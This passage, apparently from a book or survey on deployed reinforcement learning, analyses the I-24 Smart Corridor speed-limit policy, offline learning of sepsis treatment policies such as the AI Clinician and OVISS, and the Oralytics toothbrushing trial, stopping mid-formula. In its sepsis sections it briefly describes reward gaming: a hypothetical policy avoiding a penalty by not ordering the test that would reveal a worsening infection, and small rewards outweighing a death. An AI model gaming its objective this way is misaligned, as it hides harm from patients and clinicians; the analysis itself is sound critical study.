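For the sequence 70-50-30, listed in the direction of travel, the program sets the last sign first, at 30. The middle sign may then show only 30 or 40, so the mask removes 50, 60 and 70. If the policy had given 30 a probability of 0.2, 40 a probability of 0.4 and the three removed limits a combined 0.4, the probabilities after masking would be one third for 30 and two thirds for 40. If the middle sign gets 40, the first can show at most 50, and the result is 50-40-30. A full descent from 70 to 30 needs five signs, or about two miles of road, but limits may rise by any amount from one sign to the next.

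The traffic control centre required limits close to the speed of the traffic. If the policy chooses 30 mph, or chooses 70 on a crowded road, a rule replaces that choice with the next multiple of 10 above the measured speed. With traffic at 43 mph, the new limit would be 50. When the policy has chosen 30, the rule also keeps the new limit within 10 mph of the next sign downstream, so it would post 40 instead of 50 if that sign showed 30. The rule does not change choices of 40, 50 or 60. The corrected limit then becomes part of the state for the next sign upstream.

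Some stretches have a permanent maximum of 55 or 65 mph. The policy doesn't account for these maximums and can choose 70 mph anywhere, so a guard posts the lower of the policy's choice and the local maximum.

The local design rules forbid a single sign from showing a higher limit than both its neighbours, as the middle one does in 30-60-50. Two consecutive higher signs, as in 30-60-50-40, are allowed. In the 30-60-50 case, the 2024 paper replaces the middle limit with the lower neighbour, giving 30-30-50. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the higher neighbour, giving 30-50-50. Both satisfy the rule, but the second may let drivers speed up half a mile sooner. The team may have changed the correction, or one formula may be a misprint.

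The department's own traffic software makes a final check for violations before posting the limits.

### Limits that drivers can understand

Speed matching filtered the policy's output and also ruled out using variable limits to dissolve a jam, which they can otherwise do.

A jam grows when more cars join the back than leave the front. Suppose 30 cars a minute arrive and 25 leave. If signs upstream slow the approaching traffic so that only 20 a minute arrive, the jam shrinks by five cars a minute and may disappear. In the Netherlands, an algorithm called SPECIALIST used speed limits in this way on 14 km of the A12 motorway and resolved nearly 80% of the jams it acted on. But this method requires low limits on a road that still looks clear, and it works only if enough drivers obey them.

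The Tennessee authorities wanted speed limits that were easy to explain. When the signs went live in 2023, an official told NewsChannel 5 that limits would "adjust to the speeds (drivers) are going" (*Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor indicating speed limit changes*). Zhang and colleagues accept that this requirement prevents "more exotic wave dissipation designs".

The true objective therefore changed from improving traffic flow to warning drivers about traffic that had already slowed. This seems reasonable for a legal limit that people must obey without knowing what an algorithm has calculated. The change also made the problem easier to learn, because the right limit now depends mostly on speeds that nearby sensors can measure. The engineers who wrote BCOOLER's 83 limits similarly discovered their requirements by asking the people who ran the buildings.

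### Nine million decisions

From 8 March to 24 April 2024, the system logged 8,923,106 decisions. The table shows the percentage that reached the signs unchanged by any of the three guards. Peak hours are in the morning westbound, towards Nashville, and in the afternoon eastbound.

| Signs and hours | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, all day | 81.3% | 87.3% |
| All signs, peak hours | 78.3% | 84.3% |
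| Without signs that have special maximum limits, all day | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Without signs that have special maximum limits, peak hours | 93.1% | 86.6% |

Ten signs had special maximum limits, six of them westbound. Whenever the road was clear, the policy chose 70 mph for these signs and the guard lowered it. Excluding these signs is fair when measuring how well the policy does the job it was trained for. The percentages hardly changed over the first six months, when the system made 34 million decisions.

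The widely quoted figure of 98% covers the whole day, including hours of light traffic when almost any sensible controller would post 70 mph. A sign stuck at 70 would also pass the guards in those hours, because speed matching corrects a 70 only when the road is crowded. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed 13.4% of decisions, more than five times the all-day rate, mostly through speed matching. The policy handled the approach to a jam well but needed correction inside jams and where traffic was speeding up again.

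The percentages also count masked choices as the policy's own, so they do not show how often the policy would have broken the step rule without the mask.

The guards compare a limit with written rules about steps, traffic speed and local maximums, so even a rate of 100% would not be evidence of fewer crashes. A limit can satisfy every rule and still come too late to help, or drivers may ignore it. To find out whether the policy prevents crashes, somebody has to count crashes and estimate how many would have happened without it.

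### How different the real road was

On the real road, sensor data arrived every 30 seconds instead of every minute as in the simulator, and traffic moved in stop-and-go waves that the training scenario did not contain. The policy was trained on one traffic pattern, without the domain randomisation that helped the racing drones.

The 2024 paper measured this sim-to-real gap with the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the points of one sample to turn it into another. For two lists of n speeds, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is

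W = (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|)/n

If the simulated speeds are 20, 40 and 60 mph and the real speeds are 25, 50 and 69 mph, the distance between them is (5 + 10 + 9)/3 = 8 mph. Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to the policy's five inputs. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and 1,000 from the westbound peak on each of ten real days, and compared every pair of samples.

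The simulated runs were very similar to one another. Real days varied more, and the largest differences were between simulated and real traffic. The policy had therefore trained on a narrower range of traffic than occurs in a normal fortnight of rush hours, and that traffic also differed somewhat from real traffic.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the guards' rare interventions that the policy is robust to this mismatch. The rare interventions show that the policy kept producing acceptable limits, but the distance covers only what the sensors measured. It excludes how drivers respond to a sign, which was also a guess in the simulator.

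Gu and Han (2025) compared traffic speeds with posted limits in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, a University of Tennessee study for the department. Their data cover September 2023 to April 2024, mostly before the learned policy took over. Compliance was almost perfect in the slow lane and lowest in the fast lane, and drivers heading into Nashville in the morning complied less than those going home in the afternoon. Compliance looks much higher than the 5% assumed in training, but the two are hard to compare because a driver stuck in a jam complies with a limit of 30 without choosing to.

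93.9 The Duck's *TDOT and DriveTN Advance Concession Agreement for I-24 Southeast Choice Lanes* (2026) reports that the state and a private partner reached commercial close on a toll-lane project for I-24 on 30 September 2026. The new lanes would change the road itself, exposing the policy to another set of unseen states.

### Earlier and more accurate warnings

The 2025 assessment compared the learned policy with the latest version of the rule-based program it had replaced. To measure how well the signs warned drivers of slow traffic, the team used I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras that tracks individual vehicles on about four miles of the road. The team simulated drivers who followed the speeds recorded on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Whenever a driver met traffic slower than 30 mph between two signs, the team checked whether the first of those signs had shown 30 as the driver passed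 it.

The learned policy gave the right warning in 88.6% of these situations, compared with 74.4% for the rule-based program. About 1.6% of the policy's warnings were false, compared with 1.7% of the program's. The program ran in the background on the same sensor data, so both methods faced identical traffic. This is good evidence that the policy warns drivers better, at least on the seven signs that the cameras covered. The adaptability term rewarded something close to giving the right warning, so one would expect the policy to do well on this measure.

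The policy's score depended heavily on the data used. The policy appeared to give correct warnings 98% of the time when the team scored it with the same roadside radar that supplied its inputs. But the radar readings are averages over time and miss some short slowdowns, so this test could not detect the policy's failures to warn about them. Feeding the camera data to the policy raised its actual score to 94%, which suggests that the sensors caused many of the missed warnings.

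The policy also reacted faster than the rules to unexpected jams. The team hand-labelled 546 such jams in data from January to June 2024. On average, the policy lowered a limit less than a minute after a jam began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rules. The traffic control centre had recorded 337 of the jams, more than nine minutes after they began. Some staff at the centre now treat an unexpected drop in the limits as a sign of a crash and point a camera at the location.

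### Crashes and delays

The abstract of the 2025 assessment says that the signs reduced the crash rate by 26% and the rate of secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash or its queue, by 50%. The figures behind this compare the year before the signs began operating, on 20 June 2023, with the year after:

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When signs showed a reduced limit, or would have done | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
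| When signs showed the normal limit, or would have done | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total of the two rows | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% seems to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. If crashes under reduced limits would otherwise have risen by the same 12%, the reduction is 1 − 0.859/1.123, or about 24%. The total number of crashes did not fall, but traffic grew by 6.6%.

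The learned policy was in control for 104 of the 366 days in the second year. Before that, rule-based methods set the limits. Zhang and colleagues combined the two periods to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects, and they call the results preliminary. Because the periods are combined, the table can't show how much of the signs' effect that year was due to reinforcement learning. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) nevertheless credits the AI system with the 14% reduction reported in its headline.

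The split between the first two rows is also uncertain. The team had logs of what each sign showed in the second year, but for the first year it had to run old radar data through the algorithm to estimate what the signs would have shown. Gu and Han found that data too limited to represent traffic before the signs. If the estimates put about three crashes a month in the wrong row, most of the apparent effect would disappear. However, Castro and Barbour point out that total crashes on two nearby interstates rose by about 19% and 9% over the same period, so a flat total on I-24 may itself be an improvement.

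Gu and Han used those nearby interstates to model what would have happened on I-24 without the signs. The model predicted 1,314 rear-end crashes, but 1,130 occurred, a reduction of 14%. Crashes that only damaged property fell by 3.8%. Secondary crashes fell from 97 in the year before the launch to 78 in the year after, a much smaller drop than the 50% in the assessment. The study covers the whole sign system, including lane-closure signs, under both kinds of controller.

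Traffic slowed, as the simulations had suggested it might. Gu and Han found that the median delay at peak hours rose from 1.02 to 1.11 minutes per mile eastbound and from 0.96 to 1.36 westbound. Congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They suspect that cautious limits contributed, but more cars were also using the road, and westbound journeys had been getting slower for years before the signs were introduced. Castro and Barbour used different periods and measures and found almost no change in travel time.

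Because of these differences, Castro and Barbour calculate benefits of $4.98 for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han calculate $1.13. Castro and Barbour assume a 15-year life, a discount rate of 3.1%, and savings from shorter delays and fewer deaths. Gu and Han assume a ten-year life and a discount rate of 7%, and leave out both kinds of savings because they did not find good evidence for either.

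A better comparison could have kept the signs on while alternating between the learned policy and the rule-based program, as the cooling trials did with BCOOLER and its predecessor. Castro and Barbour explain that the department did not want to switch the system off and deprive the public of its possible benefits, but alternating would not have required that. Crashes are rare, so the comparison would have taken much longer than three months, but it would have separated the effect of the policy from the effect of having signs at all.

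### A hundred cars on the same road

In November 2022, before the signs went live, researchers tried to dissolve stop-and-go waves on I-24 by putting 100 automated vehicles into the traffic. The road authority had ruled out this goal for the signs. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the field test, which was the largest of its kind up to 2023.

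If the traffic ahead alternates between 10 and 50 mph, a car that holds a steady 30 mph keeps the same average speed. The drivers behind it no longer have to brake and accelerate, and nobody has to explain a speed limit to them. The car needs some room in front, because the gap shrinks and grows as the car ahead slows down and speeds up.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how researchers trained such a controller. They recorded real journeys on I-24 and replayed them in a simple one-lane simulator, where the controlled car followed a recorded vehicle. The recordings contained real stop-and-go waves, and the researchers did not have to calibrate a full traffic simulator. The car observed the speed of the vehicle in front, the distance to it, and information about traffic further ahead.

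The reward penalised energy use, harsh acceleration and unsuitable gaps. A penalty on energy alone would favour a parked car, which uses the least fuel, and so would have the same fault as the energy-only thermostat. A separate safety layer could override the network, braking when the gap became too short and closing it when it became too long. The reward also discouraged behaviour that made the layer intervene, so training took the layer into account. For the I-24 signs, by contrast, the team added the mask and the guards after training.

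In simulation, with the controller in 4% of the vehicles, fuel use fell by more than 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves. Jang and colleagues also discuss smoother flow in the road test. Replaying recordings represents the vehicle in front reasonably well, because that vehicle rarely reacts to the car behind it. It is less reliable for the neighbouring lanes, where real drivers may move into the space the controlled car leaves open. The same method could not have trained the speed-limit policy, because recordings made before the signs existed contain no drivers responding to them.

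## Choosing drugs for septic shock from hospital records

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, blood pressure falls so low that doctors give *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, as well as fluid through a drip. They have to keep adjusting both, and too much of either can do harm. Researchers have not established the best doses, so treatment varies widely.

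Reinforcement learning seems well suited to a long series of decisions with a delayed result, but a program that learns by trial and error has to try bad actions as well as good ones. The building managers in the Trane trials could let BCOOLER experiment, but no hospital would let a program experiment with doses on patients in shock. Researchers therefore use *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a policy from stored records of what doctors did. They generally have to judge the policy from such records too, although the policy was not used to treat any of the patients in them.

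### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They started from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital and built the policy from 80% of them, as follows:

1. Divide up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, each with 48 measurements such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments.
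2. Sort similar sets of measurements into 750 clusters, and treat each cluster as one state.
3. Divide the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 combinations.
4. Count how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each combination. These frequencies serve as the transition probabilities P.
5. Give a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between.
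6. Calculate the policy with the highest expected return in this model.

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the policy with different clusters, chose one, and tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Under the policy, patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. They estimated a return of 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to 100. Patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate.

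### Estimating the results of treatments nobody gave

The figure of 84.5 comes from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records made under one policy to estimate how well a new one would do. An invented hospital with 100 patients and one decision, whether to give a drug, illustrates the method.

| Patients | Received the drug | Of these, survived | Did not receive it | Of these, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
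| 20 severe cases | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 80 mild cases | 4 | 4 | 76 | 57 |

In all, 70 patients survived. Suppose a new policy would give everybody the drug. *Importance sampling* looks only at the patients who received it, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual. Doctors gave the drug to 80% of severe cases, so each of those 16 patients counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. They gave it to 5% of mild cases, so each of those four counts as 1/0.05 = 20. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is

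(8 × 1.25 + 4 × 20)/100 = 90%

Four patients supply 80% of the weight. If one of them had died, the estimate would have dropped to 70%, and the benefit would have all but disappeared. Statisticians measure this fragility with the *effective sample size*. For weights w it is

(sum of w)²/(sum of w²) = 100²/(16 × 1.25² + 4 × 20²) ≈ 6

so the 100 records are worth about as much as six.

If the hospital never recorded which cases were severe, doctors appear to have given the drug to 20% of patients at random. Each treated patient then counts as five, and the estimate is 12/20 = 60%. The drug improved survival in both groups, but it looks harmful because doctors mostly gave it to the sickest patients, a problem called *confounding*. The effective sample size also rises from 6 to 20, so this wrong estimate looks more reliable than the one that accounts for severity.

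When treatment involves many decisions, the weight of a patient's record is a product over all of them:

w = π(a₀ | s₀)/b(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁) × …

Here π is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment, and b is the doctors' probability of choosing it. If the policy always recommends one dose, π is zero for every other dose, so one disagreement removes the patient from the estimate. If doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time, about 5% of patients remain after 13 decisions (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

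### Three admissions out of 2,531

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured this loss on sepsis records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had received exactly what a learned policy recommended. Their stays lasted 3.7 four-hour steps, against an average of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

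With one version of importance sampling, never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy, because the only patients treated that way were those well enough to need neither.

The effective sample can be even smaller. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to set doses of a sedative in intensive care. They had records of 2,531 admissions, but the effective sample size was 3.33. The return estimated by importance sampling was −0.475 for the policy (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 1.2) and 0.283 for the doctors.

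A second method, *fitted Q-evaluation*, reversed the ranking, scoring the policy 0.390 and the doctors −0.051. It trains a model to predict the return from following a policy. This uses every record, but the predictions may be wrong for doses that doctors rarely gave. The doctors' score can be used to check both methods, because the records contain the real results of their treatment. Across five parts of the data, importance sampling's estimates of that score ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, while fitted Q-evaluation's ranged from −0.57 to 0.44, which is a good reason to distrust the high score it gave the policy. On 274 admissions from another country, both methods scored the policy above the doctors, though importance sampling had an effective sample size of only eight. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy needs further evaluation.

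### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In 2019 Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician. Its developers answered in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). These were some of the main points:

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| The evaluation usually scores "no drugs" above the doctors' treatment | It scores that policy only on the healthiest patients; the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor, so the same bias cannot explain its score |
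| Four-hour steps miss rapid changes | Four hours is coarse, but was a compromise with the available data |
| The reward ignores blood pressure | Survival matters to patients, and trials of different pressure targets found no difference in deaths |
| Patients with normal blood pressure would receive vasopressors | Doctors are not a gold standard, and early low doses may spare patients harmful amounts of fluid |

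Komorowski and colleagues also objected that the critics had tested a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They stressed that their own system was a proof of concept and far from ready to recommend doses for patients.

The reply on the "no drugs" policy explains the odd result but includes an admission that the method can rank a dangerous policy first. The AI Clinician's score still depends on the patients whose doctors happened to give the treatment it recommended.

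The low death rate among patients with matching doses is weaker evidence than it looks. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and deaths were lowest near a perfect match in every case. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so a large gap between the recommended and actual doses mainly identified very sick patients. According to the reply, the original graph was also flawed because it averaged the gap over a whole stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

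Komorowski and colleagues said that the AI Clinician chose only among treatments that doctors gave relatively often. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded treatments matched its recommendation. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, 5% or fewer matched.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system from its published code and examined such states in *Trajectory Inspection*. They found 15 states in which doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time. One of these states occurred 632 times in the training data, and its measurements were mostly normal. Doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial dose of vasopressor, which doctors had given six times.

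Ji and colleagues then read the notes of a patient in that state. She was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors had already reduced or stopped both treatments. Restarting them would probably have raised her risk of fluid on the lungs. In most of the futures the model simulated for her, she left intensive care still on vasopressors, which doctors would not allow.

Another patient died, although all five simulated futures ended in survival. The patient's notes recorded advanced lung cancer, but the state, which contained vital signs, laboratory values and treatments, did not include that diagnosis.

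How states are defined can also change the policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, then repeated this four times from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original policy on only 26% of treatments.

### Very ill patients whom doctors always treat

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Suppose doctors gave high doses to all 200 of the sickest patients in a data set, and 100 died. The algorithm has no records of untreated patients who were that sick, so it has to estimate how many would have died without treatment. If its estimate is 40%, lower than the 50% who died with treatment, it will recommend withholding treatment from the patients who most need it.

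The cooling plants' old records had a similar gap, which BCOOLER's engineers filled by varying the settings on purpose. But doctors can't withhold vasopressors from patients in severe shock to collect the missing data.

The usual remedy is to forbid treatments that doctors rarely gave to patients in a similar state. This prevents the policy's worst guesses, but also limits it to treatments doctors already commonly use. Gottesman and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that records may show which existing treatments work best but cannot reveal an excellent one that nobody has tried.

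### Survival or blood pressure

Survival is close to what patients and doctors want, but using it as the reward gives the algorithm only one number per patient. In the records used to train the AI Clinician, that number typically came after about 14 treatment decisions and didn't show which dose had helped. The reward is also the same for a survivor who goes home healthy and one who leaves with failed kidneys.

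The date at which survival is measured also matters. Komorowski and colleagues chose survival at 90 days because that is what patients care about. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, prefer survival until discharge from intensive care. They argue that a policy penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may learn that stabilising a patient and sending them home was a mistake.

Other measurements arrive far more often. Blood pressure is available at any time, and blood tests show *lactate*, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen. The SOFA score rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24. These measurements help the algorithm to assign credit, but they are only proxies for recovery. Komorowski and colleagues point to trials in which treatment improved such numbers but long-term survival got worse. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding the algorithm with a point for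 every step with blood pressure between 70 and 80 would favour whichever drug raises pressure most directly.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier sepsis policy that was penalised for high SOFA scores and for increases in them. Intensive treatment of severely ill patients still drew penalties because the patients were so ill, and the records held no untreated patients for comparison, so the policy learned to treat severely ill patients less. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a policy that decides which tests to order, which could avoid a penalty for a worsening infection by not ordering the blood test that would detect it.

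Potential-based shaping would let designers use hourly measurements in the reward without changing which policy is best. The potential could be an estimate of the patient's risk of death. Riachi and colleagues found that the intermediate terms in two published sepsis rewards were not potential-based.

### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine, and may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. Nobody knows the best time to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), published in the medical journal *JAMA*.

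They trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy chose whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. The discount factor of 0.99 gave a planning horizon of about 100 hours.

The main tests used 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals:

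| In the external records | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock to start | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule also had a higher estimated return. In hours when doctors did what the rule recommended, the odds of death in hospital were lower, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If a patient's risk of death is 40%, multiplying the odds by 0.81 gives a risk of about 35%. But this ratio compares hours of agreement with hours of disagreement, so it does not directly show how many lives the rule would save.

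### How small rewards can outweigh a death

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), a group made up largely of pharmacists, examine the OVISS reward in *ABC'S of AI*. A death cost 20 points, and a reduction in the norepinephrine dose earned 1. They object that small rewards can accumulate over many hours and outweigh the death penalty. Two invented patients show the problem:

| Patient | Dose reductions | Outcome | Total |
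|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Survives | 6 |
| B | 30 | Dies | 30 − 20 = 10 |

The patient who died scores higher. Discounting makes this easier, because the death comes last and shrinks most. If the dose falls every hour for n hours and the patient then dies, the total is

(1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01 − 20 × 0.99ⁿ

which is positive from n = 19 onwards. The lactate, blood pressure and SOFA terms can add further points.

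Such a long unbroken fall is unlikely, but a dose that repeatedly rises and falls could produce as much reward if only the falls counted. If every rise subtracted a point, most of these gains would cancel, much as they do with potential-based hints.

Vasopressin is known to reduce the amount of norepinephrine a patient needs, so a policy can earn this reward by starting vasopressin in almost everybody, whether or not they live longer. That would be consistent with the 87% figure. The figure would also fit a limited choice of actions, since the OVISS policy could only start vasopressin or wait. Gottesman and colleagues found that a policy that could only put patients on a ventilator did so too often, because it identified patients who needed more care but had no other treatment available. The excess disappeared once the policy could also give fluids and vasopressors.

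However, the odds ratio of 0.81 was calculated from deaths, not reward points. The reward may have led the algorithm to a strange rule, but it can't by itself have produced a link between that rule and survival.

When Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights on all the reward terms, the link with survival was no longer statistically significant. Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights make death count for even less, and they suggest the opposite test, in which the penalty for death is larger than any possible sum of small rewards. If a single term gives one point every hour for 120 hours, that penalty would have to exceed about 234 points, because discounting reduces the penalty for a death at the end to 30% of its original size.

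### How firm the odds ratio is

The result also depended on other choices. It was not significant with two-hour steps, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the odds ratio was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.11). A real treatment effect should not disappear when researchers group the same records into two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, although coarser steps may hide the timing that the rule depends on.

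The estimated gain in return is also uncertain because importance sampling had few patients whose treatment closely matched the rule. Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% started it in the hour the rule chose. For 628 patients from the original Californian hospitals who were not used to train the algorithm, the confidence interval for the gain ran from −48 to 129.

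Confounding is harder to rule out. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for the measurements they had and ran two checks in which a link with death would have been a sign of bias. Neither check found a link. But their data lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues note that the choice of antibiotics was missing too. A team that gives the right antibiotic quickly may also start vasopressin early, and the antibiotic, rather than the vasopressin, may save the patient.

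An *E-value* measures how strong such a missing factor would have to be to explain the whole result. Here it was 1.46, so a factor that made doctors 1.46 times as likely to follow the rule and divided the risk of death by 1.46 could be enough. Murray and colleagues regard this as only moderate protection against such a factor.

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L. All three were associated with more deaths than the doctors' own choices. Murray and colleagues think these rules trigger treatment too late to be a fair test, and propose a lactate threshold of 2 mmol/L instead. If a simple rule did as well as the learned policy, hospitals would have little reason to install the policy.

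Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a small benefit at most. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials mostly tested whether the drugs help, not when to start them, so better timing could still matter. One large trial found signs of a benefit in less severe shock, which is consistent with the OVISS rule's tendency to start treatment early.

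### Time steps and rewards in 2025 and 2026

Most sepsis studies copied the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) used the same 18,377 stays to train policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall, but only when they used one fixed estimate of the doctors' habits for both training and testing.

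Shorter steps also make evaluation harder, because they create more opportunities to disagree with the doctors. For the policies trained on two-hour steps, the effective sample fell as the test data became finer:

| Hours between decisions in the test data | Effective sample |
|---|---|
| 8 | 327 |
| 4 | 163 |
| 2 | 81 |
| 1 | 47 |

The test set had about 2,750 stays. These figures would have been even lower if Sun and Tang had not let each policy imitate the doctors 10% of the time, which keeps a single disagreement from removing a patient. On a scale where 100 means everybody survives, the doctors scored 94.1, and most of the selected policies scored within three points of that. The policies' doses still differed substantially from the doctors', which Sun and Tang say may limit the policies' clinical use.

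Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to design a better reward in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They had a language model read the discharge summaries of intensive-care patients and score each stay from 1, for a rapid and possibly preventable death, to 5, for a good recovery. They then trained a network to assign a reward to each four-hour step of a stay, so that the higher-scored of two stays would usually receive the higher total reward. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

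The resulting policy did about as well on mortality as one trained only on survival. Agreement with it was more strongly associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support than agreement with the survival-only policy. The same pattern appeared in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. Tan and colleagues also tested a random policy and found only weak or inconsistent associations, so they avoided the problem Gottesman and colleagues had found in the dose graphs.

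These are still associations in old records. A discharge summary is also a proxy, written by doctors who already know how the stay ended and may describe their own decisions favourably. Xu and colleagues go further and have a language model write the reward function, a method that a later section covers. They observe that designers of clinical rewards, unlike game designers, can't run the policy and watch for bad behaviour.

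### Bedside trials and a cleared warning tool

Komorowski et al. and Kalimouttou et al. both call for prospective tests of their policies before doctors use them. OVISS did not include such a test. Murray et al. compare these tests with the late-stage trials a new drug must pass, and note that most AI tools in critical care lack them.

A trial could show the recommendation to a randomly chosen half of medical teams and leave the decision to the doctors. With random assignment, unrecorded reasons for treatment would no longer bias the comparison. The policy could stay fixed throughout, unlike the one in the toothbrushing trial in the next section, which kept learning during the trial.

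On 30 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a different kind of sepsis software, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, as an aid to "prediction or diagnosis" (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). The software identifies patients who may have sepsis, and doctors decide what to do. The FDA's record lists no pre-authorised plan for later changes (the section on legal rules explains such plans). Bayesian Health (2026) calls the device the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive this clearance.

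A warning is much easier to check than a treatment policy. Records show whether a patient developed sepsis, so researchers can count missed cases and false alarms without guessing what another treatment would have done. It is harder to tell whether the warnings save lives, because that requires estimating what would have happened without them. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts. But clinicians who respond to an alert may also be less busy, or may be treating patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise, and either could account for some of the difference.

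## Toothbrushing prompts in a registered clinical trial

A reminder to brush can do little harm, so researchers can let a policy learn by trial and error on patients, which they could not do with drugs for septic shock. Oralytics is a phone app that works with an electric toothbrush. Its learning algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or news of a gift. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. A team from Harvard, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and other universities enrolled 79 patients of UCLA dental clinics for 70 days each, or 140 decisions per person. An engineering fault ruined the data of seven participants, leaving 72.

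The state consisted of the time of day (morning or evening), how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received in that week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The algorithm updated its policy every Sunday.

### What a prompt costs

The team wanted people to brush for longer without pressing too hard. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define brushing quality as

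Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the number of seconds of brushing and P the number of seconds with too much pressure. The cap removes any reason to encourage endless brushing, though a third minute still earns points beyond the two that dentists recommend. The measure also ignores which teeth get brushed, because the toothbrush had recorded that in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study. Two gentle minutes on the front teeth alone would score 120, the same as two minutes on the whole mouth.

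Brushing quality is a poor reward for a short-sighted algorithm. The team assumed that a prompt never makes the next brushing worse, so an algorithm that looks only at the next brushing has no reason to hold a prompt back. But people who get too many prompts may become annoyed or stop noticing them, and later prompts then have less effect. The team therefore trained the algorithm on

R = Q − C

where C is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. If it sends a prompt,

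C = ξ₁ · I(B̄ > 111) · I(Ā > 0.5) + ξ₂ · I(Ā > 0.8)

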